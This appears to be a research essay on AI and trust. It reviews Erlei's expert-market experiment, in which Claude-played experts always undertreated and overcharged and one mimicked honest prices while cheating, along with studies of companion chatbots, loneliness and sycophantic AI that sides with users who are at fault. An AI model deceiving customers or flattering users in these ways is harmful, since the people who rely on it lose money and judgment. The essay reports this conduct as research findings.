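In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) studied a simple market of this kind, with four experts and four customers who deal only once. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. One treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the other costs 2 and solves only a small one. Experts post a price for each treatment. A customer who chooses an expert must accept whatever treatment the expert provides and whatever price the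 expert charges, and a customer who chooses no expert gets 1.6.

Without any rules, a selfish expert will always supply the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one, *P*. The customer then has an even chance of gaining 10 and pays *P* either way, so the expected gain is

½ × 10 − *P* = 5 − *P*

The customer does better by hiring the expert than by staying away only if *P* is 3.4 or less. Prices are whole numbers, and the expert would earn nothing at 2, so competition should bring *P* to 3. The customer then expects to gain 2 and the expert earns 1, for a total gain of 3. An honest expert would supply the expensive treatment half the time, at an average cost of 4, and the total gain would be 6, so fraud should destroy half of the possible gain.

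Erlei then added one of two rules. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the price posted for it. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge. In theory, either rule restores the full gain of 6, and the customer gets 5 of it.

About 300 Americans played experts and another 300 customers. In other versions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts or both roles. The table shows each market's income as a share of the maximum possible when the AI experts were told to earn as much as they could. The 27% in the last column is what customers get when they all stay away from the experts.

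| Rule | Human experts and customers | AI experts, human customers | AI experts and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 27% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 100% |

Human experts did better than the theory predicts because most were honest. Only 15% to 20% of their decisions involved overcharging, though about 30% of the experts planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. Customers seem to have expected most experts to be honest, since 66% hired a human expert when no rule protected them, compared with 44% who hired an AI.

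Customers were right to be wary of the AI experts. With no rules, the AI always supplied the cheap treatment and charged 5 for it, so customers who hired it could expect to gain nothing, compared with 1.6 if they stayed away. Four customers together earned 3.6 with AI experts and 7.4 with human ones, while the experts' income was 5.2 with AI and 3.2 with humans. The published incomes for the human market add up to less than the percentages in the table imply, so the size of the human lead is less certain than its direction.

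Liability ensured that the work got done, but how the gain was divided depended on the AI's pricing. About as many customers hired an AI as hired a human, and the AI had to fix whatever was wrong. But it charged 8 every time, which left customers with 2, barely more than if they had hired no one. AI experts together earned 12.4 under liability, more than twice as much as human experts, and their customers earned less than customers of human experts did. An AI that had seen data from simulated AI markets charged only 6, which left customers better off than with human experts.

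The most worrying result came from an AI that had seen records of 300 human deals. Under verifiability, it learned to post prices of 4 and 8, which give the expert a profit of 2 on either treatment. When a human expert posts these prices, they are a fairly good sign of honesty, because the expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. Customers responded to the prices, and 67% hired the AI, as many as hired a human. The AI had copied the prices that honest people post, but it supplied the cheap treatment every time, so customers' trust in it was unwarranted.

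### Disclosing what the AI is told to do

In another experiment, human experts could let the AI set their prices and choose treatments for them, and a large majority did. In three of their six games, they could also choose its instructions. The most popular choices were to maximize the expert's own earnings and to maximize the combined earnings of expert and customer, and about 20% chose fairness between the two. Erlei told only some of the customers what the instructions were. These are the results without verifiability or liability:

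| AI's instructions | Told to customers? | Share of possible income | Average customer earned | Average expert earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Experts did best, and customers worst, when the AI was selfish and customers did not know it. Customers in that market earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out. When experts could choose the AI's instructions, disclosing them reversed this result. The share of customers who picked a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one instructed to maximize combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Experts who made their own decisions also lost customers, because nobody could see their intentions. With disclosure, the market did better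 than the purely human one but worse than markets with liability.

An AI system has an advantage over a human expert such as a mechanic when customers can read its instructions, because they can then better judge how far to rely on it. *A sociologist's guide to trust* (Ford, 2012) reports Cheshire's view that trust exists only between people, and that "trust" in a system usually means a judgment of its reliability or credibility.

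But disclosure worked because the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. In an ordinary market, a seller with a selfish AI would have an incentive to describe it as generous, and customers would learn to ignore such claims. For disclosure to work, someone independent would have to inspect the instructions and punish false statements about them. The experts also did not know that customers might see their choice of instructions. Sellers who knew might choose better instructions, or look for a way to hide bad ones.

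Telling customers an AI expert's true instructions does not guarantee that it will treat them honestly. When Erlei had the AI play both sides, an expert told to care only about fairness still undertreated customers half the time under verifiability. An expert told to maximize combined earnings overcharged customers 92% of the time under liability, since overcharging moves money from customer to expert without reducing the total. Labelling that second expert "works for both of us" would have been accurate but would have misled customers about the bill. Publishing how often an AI overcharges in independent tests would be more useful to customers than publishing its instructions.

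### When an AI does the buying

AI customers behaved very differently from human ones. Without liability they never hired anyone, even when the AI expert's prices offered a good deal and it would have treated them honestly. With liability they always hired someone, while about a fifth of human customers stayed away. In the Yamagishis' terms, the AI customers acted on assurance and had no trust. This protected them from selfish experts, but without liability they missed every deal with an honest one.

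If shopping agents behave like this, sellers would need an enforceable guarantee to reach the agents' owners. Large firms can afford one more easily than a newly qualified electrician, who now depends on customers willing to take a chance. Ratings might give an agent a reason to hire the electrician without a guarantee, but nobody in Erlei's market had a track record, so the experiment can't show whether an AI customer would accept a track record instead.

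Erlei's AI dates from October 2024, and newer models may be better at telling a good offer from a bad one. Other models tried at the time, including GPT-4o, could not follow the game reliably. About 60% of the people who tried to take part failed the comprehension questions, so the human customers were probably better than most people at spotting a bad deal. The experts could diagnose every problem perfectly, which real mechanics and chatbots cannot do. But a better model would not remove the seller's reason to make it selfish, and the AI agents in the die-rolling and tax experiments mostly cheated when their users asked them to.

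## Companion chatbots and contact with other people

Companion chatbots do not connect their users to other people, so they can affect trust in others only by changing how much contact users have with them or what users expect of them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classifies 27% of American adults as users of AI companions. That figure includes anyone who uses a general assistant such as ChatGPT for social, emotional or personal purposes, so many of them may not think of themselves as having an AI companion.

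Use looks similar in Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a survey of 2,028 adults. Of these, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort at least once in the previous year, though only 4% did so every day.

### How a chatbot could lower or raise trust

If Putnam is right that people learn to trust by meeting others unlike themselves, a chatbot could lower trust by taking up the time for such meetings or by removing the need for them. *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (Keeler and Murphy, 2026) offers several hypotheses about how this might happen. A chatbot gives its user some of the benefits of a relationship without requiring effort, so the user may socialize less. Other people may seem less competent by comparison, and someone who relies on a chatbot in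 social situations may become worse at getting along with people.

Chatbots that replace time with other people may mostly stop trust from growing, without necessarily making anyone more suspicious. Suppose a student has dealt with ten strangers, six of them honest, and so estimates the probability that a stranger is trustworthy at 0.6. If 80% of strangers are honest, 20 more encounters would raise the estimate to 22/30, or about 0.73. If the student spends that time with a chatbot, the estimate stays at 0.6. By this reasoning, the effect would be largest among young people, who have met the fewest strangers.

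A chatbot could also raise trust in other people. Loneliness can make people withdraw, and a chatbot that eases it, or lets a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation, might lead them to seek out other people again. This works only if the user then meets people.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

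Over the four weeks, loneliness and socializing with real people each fell by an estimated 0.02, on scales from 1 to 4 and 0 to 5 respectively. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The assigned conditions made little difference. Loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 lower with voice than with text, and 0.03 higher with personal topics than with a free choice of topic. In another abstract of the same trial, on the MIT Media Lab website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions.

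People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and socialized less, even after adjustment for their loneliness and socializing at the start. This is weaker evidence because participants decided how long to chat. A breakup in the second week, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The average participant also spent only 5.3 minutes a day with it, too little to take much time away from friends.

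To test whether a chatbot's warmth matters, Kirk and colleagues altered an AI model's internals to create versions ranging from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended and were keener on AI companionship in future. But a combined measure of loneliness and social connection differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Warmth therefore made little difference to people's social lives over the month, though this does not show how using either kind of chatbot compares with using none.

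Two smaller trials included people without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), which is some support for the hope that chatbots can lead people towards human contact. But the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships over the three weeks.

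In the other trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. New students who turn to a chatbot instead of each other may therefore miss a chance to feel less lonely. However, new students have a lot in common and are often looking for friends, so they probably get along more easily than most strangers would.

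### A trial that took AI away

Trials that add a few minutes of chatting cannot show how AI affects people who already use it regularly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI assistants. They were randomly assigned to stop for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

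Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), met people in person more often (by 0.18), and felt more supported. The gap between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change measurably. Two weeks after the trial, members of the two-week group who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

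Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they shared. They seem to have missed it as a source of help. In written comments, about 8% of responses described turning to people instead, for example by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If ChatGPT reduces human contact by replacing people as a source of help, a general assistant could displace more of it than a companion app, because far more people use one, and for more things.

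Participants knew which group they were in, and someone paid $80 to give up AI may be inclined to notice the benefits. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. The study also probably excluded the people who depend on AI most, because everyone had agreed in advance to go without it for $40 a week.

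It is also unclear whether the extra contact was the kind that teaches people to trust strangers, since a participant who talks to a cousin about a recipe already trusts that cousin. Americans kept more to themselves after 2020 without becoming less trusting, so a modest loss of everyday contact may not affect generalized trust much.

### Why lonely people may use chatbots more

Most research on companion chatbots compares people who choose to use them heavily with people who choose to use them lightly, and it usually finds that heavy users are worse off. Lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot, so this difference would appear even if chatbots had no effect on their users.

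Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 adults are lonely, and 40% of the lonely adults use a companion chatbot, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80 of the 240 users are lonely, or 33%, compared with 120 of the 760 non-users, or 16%. If the chatbot then relieved the loneliness of 20 users, 25% of users would still be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. A survey would make the chatbot look harmful even though it had helped.

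There is direct evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for social purposes. Chatbot use in turn predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a loss of social connection on a broader and more stable scale.

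*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person (standardized associations of −0.14 to −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This would be expected if chatbots replaced time with people. However, the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so someone whose friends had moved away could have turned to the chatbot afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

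A survey of 516 chatbot users in China found a correlation of only 0.036 between chatbot use and loneliness, well within what chance would produce in a sample of that size. *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness* (2026) nevertheless concludes from this survey that chatbot use contributes to loneliness. The total effect it reports, 0.029, comes from adding two chains of correlations that both pass through "negative emotions", which the survey measured with questions about worries over AI, such as whether frequent use would limit independent thinking. People who trusted chatbots more were slightly less lonely. Everyone answered only once, so even a strong correlation would not have shown whether chatbot use or loneliness came first.

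### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

A chatbot that always takes someone's side could harm their relationships even if they see other people as often as before. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For posts on a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

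The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those who read the endorsement were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. The effect was the same whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

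In the third experiment, 800 people discussed one of their own quarrels with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who used the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, a drop of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the chatbot more, although its advice was worse if they were at fault.

The comparison may overstate the harm of flattery. The other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the gap could come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Being less willing to apologize is also not always bad, since some of the 800 may have been the ones who were wronged.

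In the main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans were assigned to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have none. The researchers edited validating language out of the neutral chatbot's responses. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with their social interactions with people at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the change was in how they felt about that time. The gap between how well participants felt understood by other people and by the chatbot was 0.13 points in the flattered group and 0.56 in the neutral group.

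An extra experiment with 1,099 people was the more important test for trust. If a chatbot persuades its users that they are right in every quarrel, they may conclude that other people are usually wrong, and their estimate of *p* should fall. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that one conversation with the flattering chatbot, compared with the neutral version, made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Months of flattery could have a different effect, and people may choose a flattering chatbot. Offered all three styles without labels, 54.6% of 500 participants preferred to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

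### What a study of trust would need

None of these studies reports a separate result for generalized trust. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the four outcomes that the MIT and OpenAI researchers registered in advance: loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. The socializing scale covers contact with family and friends, not strangers. Cheng and colleagues measured trust, but only in the chatbot.

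Loneliness is a poor substitute for a measure of trust, because a person can have close friends and still think that most people would cheat them. Researchers would have to ask participants whether most people can be trusted, both before and after they use a companion chatbot, and ideally have them play a trust game with an anonymous human partner each time. They would also need to record how often participants dealt with strangers.

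A trial of whether giving up AI increases trust would have to be large. Suppose giving up AI raises in-person contact by 0.18 standard deviations, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and each standard deviation of contact adds 0.2 to trust. Trust would then rise by less than 0.04 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. Asking everyone the trust questions beforehand could halve that number if people's answers are fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues had just over 300 people in each group. A trial of that size could include a trust question at little cost, but it would detect only a large effect.

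Two weeks is also too short to detect the effect if chatbots reduce trust by stopping it from growing. Researchers could follow first-year students for several years, since they are meeting many new people and many of them already use AI. It would be better to assign whole halls of residence to different conditions than to assign individuals. When a student asks a chatbot for help instead of knocking on a neighbour's door, the neighbour loses a conversation too, and comparing the two students would not capture that loss.
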